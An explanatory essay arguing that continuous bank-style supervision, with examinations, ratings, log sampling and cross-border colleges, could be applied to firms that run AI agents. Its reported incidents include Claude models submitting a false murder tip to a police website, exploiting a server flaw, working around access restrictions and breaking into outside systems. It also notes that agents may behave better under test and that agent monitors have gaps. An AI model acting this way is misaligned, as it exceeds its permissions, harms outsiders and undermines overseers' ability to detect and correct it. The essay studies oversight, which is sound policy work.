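# Bank supervision as a model for the continuous supervision of AI agents

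## What bank supervisors do, and what an AI agent deployer is

Bank supervision is the oversight of banks by public officials who can demand unpublished information and use their own judgement in acting on it. In the United States, three federal agencies share the work: the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Their examiners read loan files, inspect computer systems, question staff and tell managers what to fix. This supervision is prudential, meaning that it concerns whether managers run a bank safely enough not to fail or harm the wider financial system.

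Many firms now run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction and have access to systems such as email, websites or payment systems. An agent's mistakes, like a bank's, can harm people who never dealt with the firm, and outsiders have little chance of foreseeing them. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post by Wills for the research group GovAI, proposes supervision modeled on banking for the companies that build the most advanced AI. Whether that model would suit the firms that run agents depends on what bank supervisors do and why governments employ them.

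### Supervision, regulation and law enforcement

Regulation sets general rules that firms must obey. In *Evolving Bank Supervision*, a speech he gave as acting head of the OCC, Hsu (2024) likens regulation to speed limits and supervision to safe driving. A driver who stays under the limit but follows the car ahead too closely would pass a speed check, but an instructor in the passenger seat would object.

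Bank supervisors check whether banks follow the rules, much as workplace safety inspectors and building code officials do in their own fields. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, argues in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that bank supervision is distinctive because supervisors also pay attention to practices no rule mentions. An examiner may tell a bank that its property lending is growing too fast even though no law limits the growth rate. Most of these messages are not legally binding, but banks usually comply, partly because the agencies can issue cease-and-desist orders, impose fines, remove a bank's officers or withhold approval of a merger. Tarullo observes that banks can become much more diligent about a supervisor's complaints when they have a merger application pending.

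Law enforcement investigators gather evidence to prove a suspected offence, but supervisors can act without suspecting one. Wills describes supervision as combining access to non-public information outside the normal investigatory process with discretion over how to respond, from informal advice to delaying a product. He also notes that officials may use this discretion arbitrarily and that firms may not know how to comply. Bank supervision has a fundamental problem of this kind because Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks. As Tarullo points out, critics can therefore blame supervisors in hindsight for almost any bank failure.

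### Why governments supervise banks

A restaurant's failure hurts its owners, staff and creditors, but a bank's failure can also hurt other banks and the wider economy. Banks that lent to the failed one may fail too. Depositors at similar banks get scared and withdraw their money. A bank that must sell assets quickly pushes down their price, which reduces the value of the same assets for everyone else who holds them. If enough banks weaken together, even creditworthy businesses and households cannot borrow, and a recession deepens. Economists call these costs negative externalities, and a bank's owners have no reason to count them when deciding how much risk to take.

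Lenders normally restrain a reckless borrower by charging higher interest or withdrawing their money. Deposit insurance removes much of that restraint. Since the 1930s the FDIC has guaranteed deposits up to a limit, so most depositors have little reason to ask what their bank does with the money. The guarantee discourages panics, but it also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Very large banks have a further advantage if their creditors expect the government to rescue them.

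Governments could remove nearly all the risk of bank failure by letting banks hold only government bonds, but then banks would make no loans. If policymakers want banks to lend, they have to choose how much risk of failure to accept. They could not enforce a limit of, say, 1 per cent, because, as Tarullo notes, nobody can observe a bank's risk of failure the way an environmental inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney. The people who write banking rules therefore rely on observable stand-ins, the most important of which is capital.

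A bank's capital is what it owns minus what it owes. It is the part of the bank's funding that belongs to its owners, not a pile of cash in a vault. A bank with $100 million of loans that owes its depositors $92 million has $8 million of capital. If $5 million of the loans go bad, the owners absorb the loss and the depositors are still safe. If $10 million go bad, the bank owes more than it owns.

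Riskier assets call for a thicker cushion, so regulators give each class of asset a risk weight. In simplified form the requirement is

capital ≥ *k* × (*w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + …)

where each *A* is the amount of an asset, each *w* is its weight and *k* is the minimum ratio. With *k* at 8 per cent, $100 million of loans with a weight of 100 per cent require $8 million of capital. Bonds with a weight of zero require none. Regulators choose the weights largely from the past performance of each class.

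Banks can satisfy this formula while the risk behind it grows. The first international capital rules gave a zero weight to lines of credit (promises to lend on request) of up to one year, and a weight of 50 per cent to longer ones. Banks responded by writing many lines that ran for just under a year. At an 8 per cent ratio, a $100 million line needed $4 million of capital if it lasted 366 days and none if it lasted 364. The banks were within the rules, but their zero-weight lines now carried more risk than the mix of shorter lines on which regulators had presumably based the weight. Two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York wrote about this shift, which they could see but the public could not.

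Regulators later imposed charges on all committed lines. Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer lines that are "uncommitted" on paper, with an informal assurance that the bank will honour them. This is hearsay, but it illustrates his point, because banks do not formally report such lines and an official would need to be inside the bank to discover them. A bank can also take on more risk than the weight allows for without trying to evade the rules, for example by failing to verify its borrowers' income or by using a faulty risk model, the statistical model with which it estimates its possible losses.

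An information asymmetry underlies all these cases. The bank knows more about its risks than the supervisor does, and far more than the public. A published balance sheet shows how much a bank has lent against commercial property, but not how carefully. Bad loans can perform well for years until a downturn exposes them. Banks can also change their business quickly, because they deal in money and have no equipment to retool.

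Tarullo concludes from this that supervisors have a fairly modest job. Policymakers struck a balance between credit and safety when they wrote the rules, and supervisors should stop banks from undermining that balance but should not quietly make the rules stricter. Where no rule exists, supervisors have to strike the balance themselves. Officials who began supervising AI agents before legislators had written detailed rules would usually have to do the same.

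Hsu stresses a wider range of dangers, including cyberattacks and technology breakdowns. When a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines in 2024, banks were largely unaffected, which he credits in part to years of pressure from examiners. He was defending his own agency, and he does not compare these banks with similar ones that examiners had not pressured. Still, the example is closer to the kind of failure one would expect from an AI agent than bad loans are.

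### Agents, developers, deployers and users

An AI agent is an AI model given tools and permissions so that it can carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction. Software gives the model a task and a set of tools, such as a web browser and a company database. The model chooses an action, the software executes it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or something stops it. An agent run is one task from start to finish. The software can log every step of a run in what AI companies usually call a transcript, which would be an examiner's closest equivalent to a loan file.

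The developer is the company that trains the AI model. The deployer is the firm that puts agents to work and grants their permissions, and the user is the person who gives an agent its task. One company can fill more than one of these roles.

If a bank rents an AI model and uses agents to match payments with invoices in its back office, the bank is the deployer and its clerks are the users. The bank decides whether an agent may only propose a correction or may also move the money. The developer may know almost nothing about that decision, and a customer whose payment is misdirected may never learn that an agent handled it.

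A company that offers personal agents to consumers has less control over its agents. It is the deployer, whether it trained the AI model or rents one, and it sets the outer limits on what the agents can do. But each user adds permissions by connecting an email account or a payment card, so the company runs a vast number of slightly different agents in settings it did not choose.

Some AI companies run agents internally, for research, testing or programming. The developer and deployer are then the same firm, and the users are its own staff. The volume of logs can be enormous. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models, describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude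 reviewed those. Many of the transcripts came from training and tests, so the total does not measure useful work. An earlier search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a relevant batch that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the omission while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator.

### What "continuous" means

Continuous supervision means a constant flow of information and a standing team, with deeper examinations at intervals. By contrast, an official who approves a product before release examines it once, and a yearly auditor reviews a past period, usually by sampling. For the larger American banks, the agencies keep teams that each follow a single bank. Other teams carry out horizontal examinations, which examine many banks at once on a single question, such as cyber risk.

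Bank supervisors don't watch every transaction. Hsu complains that people expect them to be omniscient, when they must choose where to look. He compares their work to exercise, in which no single session matters much and the benefit builds up over time. The comparison is fair, though it also suggests why the benefit of supervision is so hard to prove.

Approval before release works poorly as the only check on agents, because much of an agent's behaviour depends on what the deployer does afterwards. A deployer can rewrite the instructions or connect a new tool in an afternoon, and an annual auditor might not hear of it for months. Under continuous supervision, the deployer would report such changes and any incidents as they happened, and a standing team could ask for the logs.

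Some firms already watch their own agents in this way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that automatically checks for attempts by an AI model to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Other monitors review transcripts afterwards. A supervisor would have the right to check whether these controls work and which agent runs they do not cover, but would not replace them.

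### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's AI models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was using the model itself, with no outside customer involved. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set Claude to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and perform them. One page had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page.

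ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reproduces the list of prohibitions Anthropic had given Claude. The list barred Claude from buying things, opening or logging in to accounts, typing in personal details and sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. As with the 364-day credit line, the rules left a gap, although here nobody was trying to exploit it.

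The police website marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after the submission, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police, who had not known about the incident until then, called the delay "unacceptable".

Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers the tip along with other cases. In some, Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or had worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each government agency involved. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that most of the cases came to light through a review of transcripts that Anthropic began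 in July. The review started with cybersecurity tests and the most severe kinds of incident, and turned to milder cases only later. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring is reliable.

The harm was small partly by luck, because the tip went to spam for reasons the police have not explained. Approval before release would hardly have helped. Anthropic had released Claude Haiku 4.5 the previous October, and the trouble came from the task, the open internet and the gap in the instructions. A yearly auditor might eventually have found the transcript if it fell within the sample. A standing team of examiners would not have needed to find it, because they could have asked months earlier which agent runs could reach live websites, how soon anyone reviewed the logs of those runs, and how quickly the company would warn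 an outsider whom an agent had affected.

No one can know whether those questions would have shortened the 81 days. Anthropic found the tip itself and published an account of the case. But it also decided which logs to search first and how much to disclose, and Rijo notes that it gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of agent runs in which they occurred. An official with powers like a bank examiner's could have demanded both figures.

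## Examiners and ratings, 1863 to the 1990s

American bank examiners could demand a bank's books long before they could do much about what they found. In the early 1800s, state officials usually examined a bank only when they suspected trouble. The FDIC's *Bank Examination and Supervision* describes these examinations as superficial and generally ineffective because the officials had too little power to enforce anything. In 1863, only five states examined their banks regularly.

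In 1863, during the Civil War, Congress created a system of national banks and a new official, the Comptroller of the Currency, to oversee them. A revised law in 1864 let the comptroller appoint examiners "as often as shall be deemed necessary and proper" but gave little guidance on what they should do. *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* (Conti-Brown and Vanatta, 2025) shows that examiners took a broad view of the job. One who visited a bank in Le Roy, New York, in 1866 commented on the officers' finances, the loans, the record books and the doors of the safe, but he could not order the bank to change any of them. Short of closing a bank, examiners could only "guide, nudge, and cajole".

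A supervisor whose only real power is to close banks will seldom use it, because closing a bank over a few careless loans would do more harm than the loans. The power to close a weak bank or spare it also lets a dishonest examiner demand money for leniency. Charles Callender, who examined banks in New York City, had a reputation for letting weak banks stay open. After three of them failed in 1871, the public learned that he had been extorting money from the banks he examined.

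Honest examiners had too little time. John Jay Knox, then comptroller, told Congress in 1881 that nobody could unravel months of false bookkeeping in a visit of a day or two. He wanted each bank's directors to watch its staff, and the examiners to watch the directors. The Federal Reserve still works on much the same principle. Managers are responsible for finding and controlling their bank's risks, and examiners mainly check whether they do this well.

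Comptrollers kept asking for more power. In 1908 Lawrence Murray asked Congress for a law that would take him "out of the category of a common scold". In 1913 Congress replaced examiners' fees for each examination with salaries, and in the 1930s it let the FDIC withdraw a bank's deposit insurance. Few banks could have survived losing their insurance, so withdrawing it was almost another way to close them.

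The Financial Institutions Supervisory Act of 1966 began to give the agencies options between reprimanding a bank and closing it. They could now order a bank to stop a specific unsafe practice, and suspend or remove its officers. In 1978 Congress added fines and let the agencies issue orders against individuals as well as banks. Conti-Brown sees such laws as part of a long-standing pattern. Members of Congress yell at supervisors after a crisis or scandal and then give them more discretion, he says in Brookings' *The History of Bank Supervision in America and the Road Ahead* (2025), a conference transcript.

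### The CAMEL rating

Supervisors need a way to tell which banks need which remedies. In 1979 the federal agencies began using a common rating system called CAMEL, named after its five components. Capital adequacy is the size of the owners' cushion against losses. Asset quality mostly means how likely borrowers are to repay. Management includes the board of directors. Earnings matter because a profitable bank can rebuild its capital after a bad year. Liquidity is the bank's ability to meet withdrawals without selling assets at a loss. In January 1997 the agencies added an S for sensitivity to market risk, meaning how badly a change in interest rates, exchange rates or other market prices would hurt the bank.

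Examiners score each component from 1, the best, to 5, and use their judgement to give the bank an overall score. According to the FDIC's *Bank Examination and Enforcement*, a 2 means a bank is operating adequately, a 3 means supervisors have some concerns, and a 5 means it will probably fail within a year. The scores are confidential. Until 1997 examiners told a bank its overall score but not its component scores.

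Many bank ratings went out of date in the 1980s because examinations became less frequent. From 1979 to 1984 the OCC and the FDIC each cut their field examiners by about a fifth, mainly through hiring freezes. They also relied more on computers to screen banks' financial reports, and the FDIC's *Off-Site Surveillance Systems* notes that this screening helped to justify fewer visits and fewer examiners. The average time between examinations grew from 379 days in 1979 to 609 in 1986, while the number of troubled banks rose quickly.

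Computers were replacing examiners' visits, but their forecasts used banks' reports, which those visits helped keep accurate. An examiner who reads the loan files can tell whether a bank is reporting its bad loans honestly. With fewer visits, the reports became less reliable, and so did any forecast that used them.

Of the 1,617 banks that failed between 1980 and 1994, about 36 per cent had an overall rating of 1 or 2 two years beforehand. If one counts only ratings less than a year old at that point, the figure falls to 26 per cent. Stale ratings therefore explain part of the problem, but examiners also gave good scores to many banks they had examined recently. One reason is that the scores described a bank's present condition. Many banks that failed earlier had grown very quickly or lent heavily against commercial property, but examiners generally did not mark other banks down for doing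 the same while their borrowers were still paying. A firm could likewise earn a good rating because its AI agents have not yet caused an incident.

The FDIC calls the cuts in examination a policy failure, though it concedes that nobody can show how much they cost. In 1991 Congress required a full on-site examination every year, or every 18 months for small banks with high ratings. The OCC's *Bank Supervision Process*, a handbook for examiners, defines a full examination as one broad enough to support every CAMEL score and a conclusion about the bank's risks.

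### Standing teams at the largest banks

A yearly visit suits a small bank better than a large one, whose business may change a great deal between visits. In 1986 the OCC placed resident examiners in the 11 largest banks it supervised, and in the early 1990s it did the same at some large regional banks.

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2015) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised its supervisory teams. In 2014 the team assigned to each of the largest firms had between 9 and 21 members, with an average of 13. Some members followed the firm's finances, some a line of business, and others the way managers ran the company. An average of nine specialists in subjects such as credit risk or the firm's risk models joined them. The teams were small compared with the biggest banks, which employed more than 200,000 people.

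The teams work in layers. In the lightest, continuous monitoring, they read the firm's internal reports and meet its managers regularly. They are especially interested in reports to the board, because these show what the people in charge knew when they made a decision. A team member might ask, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Several members may put the same question to different managers, since inconsistent answers can point to a problem. A team can request any report the firm produces and receives far more than it can study closely, so much of the reading consists of looking for changes.

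If something looks wrong, the team can ask for extra data and test a few transactions. The Federal Reserve calls this enhanced continuous monitoring. A formal examination may involve the same work, but it has a fixed procedure and takes longer to start and finish, so supervisors often prefer the informal version. In 2014 formal examinations, including horizontal ones, took up less than a third of the staff time devoted to the largest firms, while routine monitoring and other duties took up about 60 per cent.

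People who spend years with one bank may start to see things its way, so the Federal Reserve makes team members move on after five years at most, with occasional extensions for the heads. The heads stayed for only 2.3 years on average, which must have limited how well some of them knew a very complicated firm. The New York teams were also moving out of the banks' offices, where they spent 55 per cent of their hours in 2014, down from about 90 per cent in the previous decade. Remote access to the banks' systems had made desks there less necessary, and managers hoped distance would help the teams stay independent.

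In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Hsu proposes an even lighter layer, in which software would check routine documents so that people could focus on work that needs judgement. The experience of the 1980s suggests that someone would still have to verify what the software was reading.

### An examination from start to finish

Hsu writes that an examination can take a team of up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks. The examiner in charge first reads earlier reports and correspondence, then writes a planning memo that sets out the questions to answer and the tests to perform. At the Federal Reserve, this planning is based on a yearly plan for each firm, which the firm does not see.

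The examiners then send the bank a letter asking for records. In the past they often arrived unannounced, especially at small or troubled banks, but they now give notice so that staff can gather the files. They interview managers about how the bank approves loans and what it does when a borrower falls behind.

The most experienced examiners usually review the loans. They first decide what share of the portfolio to read, based on the bank's last rating, recent trends and the local economy. They then add any loans that examiners criticised last time, any whose borrowers have stopped paying, any on the bank's own watch list and any to the bank's insiders. Larger banks have too many loans for this, so the agencies use sampling instead. At a bank with serious problems, examiners may read 70 per cent or more of the portfolio.

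Suppose one file concerns a $2 million loan for a shopping centre. The borrower has never missed a payment, so the loan looks healthy in the bank's published figures. But the file shows that half the shops are empty and that the borrower has been paying the interest out of the loan itself. The examiner discusses the loan with the loan officer, then passes it or puts it in one of four classes: special mention, substandard, doubtful or loss. The last three classes originated at a 1938 conference of the agencies, although their present names date from 1949. If many such loans turn up, the examiner in charge can enlarge the sample.

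At the end of an examination, the examiners present their conclusions to the bank's managers, who can dispute them, and often to the board. The written report that follows may include supervisory findings, which describe faults that the bank must correct. The Federal Reserve calls an ordinary finding a "matter requiring attention" and has a separate category for urgent ones. The next level is a confidential agreement, which may restrict what the bank can do until it fixes its problems. The highest level is formal actions, most of them public, such as fines and cease-and-desist orders. Supervisors can start at any level.

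According to Eisenbach and colleagues, the largest firms under the New York Fed received about 1,340 ordinary findings and 160 urgent ones from January 2011 to November 2014, but only about 20 confidential agreements and 20 formal actions. Supervisors rarely used the heavier remedies, though these figures cannot show whether the lighter ones were enough. Follow-up is slow. The team has to check that a repair works and will last. About half of the ordinary findings had closed by the end of the period, after an average of 1.4 years, and the rest had been open for an average of 1.7 years.

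### The same visit to a retailer that runs agents

Imagine an online retailer that runs customer-service agents on a rented AI model. The agents look up orders, issue refunds of up to $200 and write to suppliers, and they complete 10 million runs a year.

The examiners would first ask for a list of agents, with each one's AI model and version, instructions, tools and permissions, number of runs, and the name of the person responsible. They would compare this list with the records of the payment and email systems. If an account has been issuing refunds and no agent or employee on the list is using it, the retailer does not know what it is running, and the examiners would record that as a finding before reading any logs.

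Next they would read the incident records, including customer complaints and actions that the retailer's own controls had blocked. They would want to know how long each problem lasted before someone noticed it, and how long the people affected waited to be told. The false tip in Philadelphia involved both delays.

The examiners would then choose runs to read, much as they choose loans. They might take every refund above $150, every run that triggered an alarm, every message to an outsider that drew a complaint, and a random sample of the rest. For each run, they would check whether the agent had permission for what it did and whether the log matches the payment system's records.

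They could also replay a run, which has no real equivalent for a loan. Engineers would give the agent the same task in a sealed copy of the retailer's systems, where it cannot send real money or email. An AI model may act differently each time, so they would repeat the task perhaps 100 times and count how often the fault recurs. This works only if the retailer has kept the instructions and the results that each tool returned, and if the developer still offers that version of the AI model. Even then, the agent may behave better than usual if something in the copy suggests a test, so a replay without the fault is weaker evidence than one in which it recurs.

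The examiners might interview an engineer, a customer-service manager and a senior executive, and ask each of them who can switch off the refund agent and how that person would know when to do it. Three different answers would suggest that nobody has decided.

The examiners would finish by rating the retailer. CAMEL's management score would carry over almost unchanged, and the quality of the agents' runs could replace the quality of the loans. Capital, earnings and liquidity have no obvious counterparts, because a retailer can be very profitable and still have careless agents. More useful scores would cover how tightly the firm limits permissions, how well it detects faults, and how quickly it can stop an agent and undo the damage. There is no decades-long record of failed deployers to test these scores against, so supervisors should expect to revise them.

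Suppose the examiners find that the agent sometimes refunds the wrong person when two customers share a name. They could issue a finding with a deadline. If the fault is costing customers money, they could narrow the agent's permissions so that it only proposes refunds and an employee approves them. A cap of 1,000 refunds a day would limit the damage while engineers fix the fault. If the retailer cannot explain the fault, the examiners could pause all refunds by agents but still let them look up orders.

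A pause is much easier to reverse than the closure of a bank, and it can apply to a single permission. But if the retailer has dismissed the people who used to handle refunds, customers will have to wait, so examiners should ask in advance who would take over.

The speed at which AI agents change is a harder problem. A bank might take more than a year to repair its lending procedures, and an examiner's finding about them would still make sense. The retailer could replace its AI model twice during a twelve-week examination. A finding about a particular error may then describe an agent that no longer exists, but a finding about how the retailer tests changes would still apply. For the same reason, a rating should lapse after a major change to the AI model or its permissions instead of lasting until the next scheduled visit.

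A new supervisor would also need trained people. When the FDIC opened in 1933, it had about three months to examine 7,834 banks that wanted deposit insurance. It borrowed examiners from the OCC and the states, recruited bankers, and had nearly 1,700 examiners at work by December. No agency has a comparable reserve of people who know how to examine AI agents. Many of the people who could do it work for developers. Even in banking, a new examiner needs three to five years of training.

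### Looking for one fault in 100,000 runs

Sampling works well for loans because a bank in trouble usually has many bad ones. If 5 per cent of its loans are bad, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Serious faults in agent runs may be far rarer. With *p* as the share of runs that are faulty and *n* as the number of runs in the sample, the condition for being 95 per cent sure of seeing one is

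1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

For small values of *p*, this requires a sample of about 3/*p*. If one run in 100,000 is faulty, the examiners must read about 300,000 runs. At 200 runs a day, that would take one examiner 1,500 working days, or nearly seven years.

Permissions can shorten the task. Suppose only 200,000 of the retailer's 10 million runs involved a refund, and all 100 faulty runs were among them. One in 2,000 refund runs would then be faulty, and a sample of 6,000 would be enough, which would take 30 days to read. But the examiners would need to know in advance where faults were likely, and they would miss an agent that disclosed a customer's address while looking up an order.

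The alternative is to have software screen every run. Assume that it catches 90 per cent of faulty runs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of good ones. Applied to all 10 million runs, it would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faulty runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

The examiners now have about 10,090 flagged runs to read, which takes some 50 days instead of 1,500, and they will see 90 faults instead of perhaps one. Only about one flagged run in 112 is faulty, so a tired reader could easily approve a faulty one.

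The ten missed faults are among almost 10 million unread runs, or about one in every million. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one by random sampling, the examiners would need to read 3 million runs, or 15,000 days' worth, so in practice they will not find the faults this way.

How much this matters depends on why the software missed the ten faults. If it misses faults at random, the ten probably resemble the 90, and the retailer will remove most of them when it corrects the causes of the others. If the software detects wrong refunds well but often misses disclosed addresses, all ten may be disclosures. The examiners would then learn nothing about them from the flagged runs, and the retailer would go on disclosing addresses with a clean report. Other firms that use the same software would miss the same kind of fault.

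Examiners should therefore test the software as well as read what it flags. They could plant many kinds of faulty runs in the logs without telling the monitoring staff, then count how many the software catches. They should also check that it receives every log, because a catch rate of 90 per cent applies only to the runs it scans. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by Claude failed because it did not scan every run. In October 2026, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that outside testers with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

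A second screening tool can help estimate how many faults remain. Suppose the first tool finds 90 faults, the second finds 80, and 72 faults appear on both lists. If the tools make their mistakes independently, the estimated total is 90 × 80 ÷ 72, or 100. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. But if both tools run on the same AI model, they will tend to miss the same faults, which makes the estimate too low. With 79 faults on both lists, the estimate would be about 91 even if the true total were still 100.

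## Colleges of supervisors for banks that cross borders, from 1974

A bank examiner's authority ends at the border, but many banks have offices in more than one country. Until the 1970s, no international agreement settled which country's officials should supervise those offices. Supervisors worked this out piecemeal, mostly after banks had failed.

On 26 June 1974 the West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne that had lost heavily on foreign exchange. It was late afternoon in Germany but still morning in New York. Banks that had already paid Herstatt in German marks that day did not receive the dollars they were owed in return. Herstatt was fairly small, but its closure hurt banks in several countries.

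The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, an association of rich countries, responded by founding what is now the Basel Committee. According to the committee's own history, it first met in February 1975, and its members now come from 28 jurisdictions. It writes standards, which its members must then put into their national rules.

The Basel Committee's first important paper, the Concordat of 1975, divided the work between a bank's home supervisor, in the country of its head office, and the host supervisors in other countries where it operates. A foreign branch is part of the bank itself, so the home supervisor was mainly responsible for its solvency. A foreign subsidiary is a separate company with its own capital, so its solvency was mainly the host supervisor's responsibility. Host supervisors also monitored whether branches and subsidiaries had enough cash from day to day.

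Banco Ambrosiano, of Milan, owned a holding company in Luxembourg that borrowed from foreign banks, and much of the money ended up with shell companies in Panama and elsewhere. Luxembourg's officials did not supervise the holding company because it was not legally a bank, and Italian officials could see little of its business. When the group collapsed in 1982, the Italian authorities protected depositors in Milan but would not pay the Luxembourg company's creditors. The committee rewrote the Concordat the next year. Home supervisors now had to oversee a banking group "as an economic unit", in the words of the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, including any companies in it that nobody supervised individually.

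### BCCI

This arrangement depends on a home supervisor willing and able to look at the whole group. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which the Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi founded in 1972, effectively had none. *The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate report on BCCI, explains why. BCCI's holding company and one of its main banks had Luxembourg charters but did no banking there, so Luxembourg's officials did not supervise the group. Another main bank had its charter in the Cayman Islands, which did not supervise the banks it licensed. Managers ran the business from London, where the Bank of England considered BCCI a foreign bank and therefore someone else's responsibility. BCCI also used two auditors, so neither saw all the accounts.

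Hansard (1992), the record of debates in the British Parliament, reports that BCCI's Luxembourg bank had 47 branches, its Cayman bank had 63, and its other subsidiaries and affiliates had 255 offices. A speaker in that debate said that the full fraud began to emerge only in BCCI's last years, when its supervisors formed a college and a single firm, Price Waterhouse, took over the worldwide audit. The decisive warnings came from the auditors, so the discovery can't be credited to the college alone.

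In the spring of 1990 Price Waterhouse told the Bank of England that it had found huge loan losses and evidence of fraud at BCCI. The Bank tried to keep BCCI open through an agreement that April, under which the government of Abu Dhabi guaranteed the losses, the auditors certified the accounts, and all of them kept the problems secret. The Federal Reserve had asked the Bank about BCCI's loans secured on shares in First American, a Washington bank that BCCI secretly controlled. The Bank withheld what it knew, which delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. Also in April 1990, the Basel Committee, to which the Bank belonged, published a paper on improving the flow of information between supervisors.

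Supervisors closed BCCI in July 1991. The Senate report gives most of the credit to Robert Morgenthau, a Manhattan prosecutor whose criminal investigation had forced them to act. In 1992 the Basel Committee turned parts of the Concordat into minimum standards. Host supervisors now had to check whether a foreign bank's home supervisor could oversee the whole group, and if not, they could restrict the bank or keep it out.

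### How a college works

A supervisory college is a standing group of the authorities that supervise one cross-border firm. Supervisors had set up many colleges before the crisis of 2007 to 2009. The G20 governments pressed for more after Lehman Brothers' failure left several countries dealing with separate pieces of one firm. The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014), which revised guidance from 2010, describes how colleges should operate.

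The home supervisor leads the college and decides whom to invite. It should consider how much each foreign office matters both to the bank and to the host country, because a subsidiary that makes up 2 per cent of a group may be the largest bank in a small country. But members tend to share less as a college grows, so home supervisors often create a core of a few authorities and a wider college that receives more general information.

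Core members may exchange risk assessments, serious examination findings, stress test results and the bank's plans for capital and cash. For the largest banks, they should meet in person at least once a year, and they use calls and secure websites between meetings. At least one home supervisor sends the others a quarterly newsletter. Members can also share work, such as reviewing a risk model that the bank uses in several countries. They sometimes invite the bank's managers to part of a meeting.

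A college generally has no binding powers. If a host supervisor thinks the parent bank is taking too much risk, it can object, but the home supervisor decides. Colleges in the European Union are an exception, since their members jointly make some decisions on how much capital and cash a bank must hold. Members of colleges usually sign confidentiality agreements, but these cannot override national secrecy laws. For the most important banks, a separate crisis management group plans for failure and takes over from the college when a bank is close to failing. The committee admits that it is not always clear when this handover should happen, and that the law may stop a home supervisor from sharing information in a crisis.

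### Why supervisors hide bad news

The Basel Committee surveyed home and host supervisors in 2011 and 2012 and found that several colleges shared risk assessments, stress test results and capital plans. BCCI's supervisors had no comparable arrangement for most of the bank's existence. But the surveys relied on supervisors' accounts of their own practices, so they can't show whether colleges made banks safer or whether members would be as open about a bank that was about to fail.

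There is good reason to doubt that home supervisors would share bad news with host supervisors. Suppose a home supervisor discovers a large hidden loss and thinks the bank has a 60 per cent chance of recovering if the news stays secret. A host supervisor who knew would probably stop the local subsidiary from lending cash to its parent, to protect local depositors. If that cut the chance of recovery to 40 per cent, sharing the news would make an expensive failure at home 20 percentage points more likely and would mostly benefit depositors abroad. The Bank of England was in a similar position in 1990, when it feared that openness would cause a run on BCCI and wreck the rescue.

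Hosts can foresee this. If they expect to hear bad news late, they may make subsidiaries keep extra cash even when the bank is sound, which makes the whole group more expensive to run. Regular meetings should help, because supervisors who deceive each other will find it harder to get help later. But that may not be enough to keep them honest when they face the losses from a major bank failure.

### An American AI model and an Austrian claim

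Suppose an American developer trains an AI model, and a cloud company runs it in an Irish data centre. A German insurer uses the model to build agents that handle claims for its Austrian subsidiary. The agents read claim forms, ask for missing documents and can reject claims worth up to €2,000.

The developer then updates the AI model. The agents start to reject some valid Austrian claims because they are looking for a document that customers need in Germany but not in Austria. Several authorities could see part of the problem:

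| Authority | What it could see | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| BaFin, the German financial supervisor | The insurer's logs, permissions and tests | Complaints in Austria, and what the developer changed |
| FMA, the Austrian financial supervisor | Complaints and the subsidiary's records | The German parent's logs and tests |
| The EU's AI Office | The developer's documents and the AI model | Individual claims |
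| Irish authorities | Security and data protection at the data centre | Why the agents reject claims |
| US government testers | Results of any tests they ran on the AI model | How the insurer uses it |

Nobody designed this structure to evade supervision, as BCCI's managers did, but it would leave the authorities with a similar problem.

BaFin would be the natural chair of a college, because the German insurer sets the agents' permissions and can switch them off. European insurance supervisors already run colleges led by the home supervisor, so this would not need a new kind of body. The FMA would be a core member. The AI Office could join when a fault might lie in the AI model, and the Irish and American authorities could receive less detailed information.

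The college would mainly exchange changes to the AI model, supervisory findings and incidents. BaFin would tell the FMA before the insurer switched to the new version, so that Austrian officials could watch for a jump in complaints. If BaFin had found a year earlier that the insurer tested updates only on German claims, it should have told the FMA about that too. The FMA would report wrongful rejections within a day or two, without waiting for an annual meeting. BaFin could then order the insurer to return to the old version or have employees check every rejection. The FMA could make the Austrian subsidiary stop relying on the agents, but it could not give orders to the developer.

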